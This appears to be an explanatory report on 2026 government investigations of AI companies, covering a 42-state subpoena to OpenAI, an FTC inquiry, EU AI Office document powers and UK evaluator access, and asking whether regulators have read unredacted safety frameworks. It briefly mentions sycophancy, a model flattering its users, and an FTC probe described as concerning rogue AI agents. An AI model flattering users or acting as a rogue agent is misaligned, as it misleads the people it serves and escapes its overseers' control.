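On 12 June 2026, 42 attorneys general, the largest group of states to question OpenAI that year, served it with a subpoena through New York's attorney general. They were interested mainly in its customers. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's list of the subpoena's subjects, which include advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users. The list also includes "company policies", which could cover a safety framework, though nothing reported about the investigation suggests that the states wanted one. OpenAI said publicly that it took their concerns seriously and would engage constructively, but no account of what it gave them has appeared.

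Florida's attorney general has asked a court for a temporary order barring the company from further frontier development unless outsiders supervise it, according to Tom's Hardware. If a judge granted the order, those outsiders might see far more of the company's safety work than any state is known to have obtained by asking. No decision appears to have been reported.

The federal inquiry is broader still. A senior official at the Federal Trade Commission told Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs to find out what dangers their technology poses to consumers. Reuters called it the first official American enforcement action to deal with rogue AI agents, but Alabama had issued its subpoena six weeks earlier, so that description may be accurate only for federal action. The agency has not published its demands or the companies' answers, and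 Myrow cautioned that such investigations can take years.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, including by demanding documents. The Commission does not appear to have published any request for information it sent that month, or any company's reply, so outsiders can't tell what it asked for or received. The Next Web wrote in late August that Europe had no equivalent to Alabama's action, which was true of public subpoenas, but the Commission could by then have sent a similar demand in confidence.

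Martino Lena doubts that the AI Office would learn enough from documents alone. Companies make many judgements that are not purely technical, such as when to stop testing or which kind of error to prefer, and they don't have to identify these as choices. She wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points where such judgements arise. Each company would record what it decided at each point and why, and officials could compare the answers. Hungary has proposed the more direct approach of having EU safety teams work inside the labs.

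The UK's AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to give it access to their models. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, the company promised to admit embedded outside evaluators.

New York's new office has no record to report yet, because the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

### Why a request for a full framework could stay secret

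Officials may have read unredacted frameworks even though no case is publicly known. The public learned of each American inquiry because somebody chose to reveal it. California and Alabama announced their subpoenas, the Wall Street Journal saw the one from the 42 states, and a federal official spoke to a reporter. Another agency could have made the same demands privately.

There may already be an example in California. The quoted passage of the complaint mentions the attorney general's "subpoenas", but his office announced only one. The other could be a routine follow-up. Earlier in the year, his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, so it could have requested OpenAI's internal documents in that case too.

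Companies have little reason to disclose what they gave regulators. SB 53 would not require a developer to announce that it had handed over its full framework, and the news might worry its customers. OpenAI's plans to list on the stock market could change that slightly. Lyn reported that the company confidentially filed the paperwork in June, and American securities rules require listed companies to disclose significant legal proceedings. Investors might learn of an investigation that way, but probably not which documents the investigators had read.

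California's attorney general could also receive the missing text in a confidential report from an employee, and the company itself might never find out.

The AI Office is the official body most likely to have read a full framework, because companies that follow the EU Code give it access automatically. If a fuller text of OpenAI's governance framework exists, the office should be able to read it, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that it has done so because the office has a duty of confidentiality.

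An American investigator who asks only for the unredacted framework might not get the unpublished material. OpenAI marks no redactions in the main parts of its governance framework, so it could truthfully send the document already on its website. The unpublished figures and procedures are probably in other files, such as the incident response plan or dated records of when the company set its pass marks. Alabama's demand for all materials on any policy or protocol would cover some of those files, whatever OpenAI called them.
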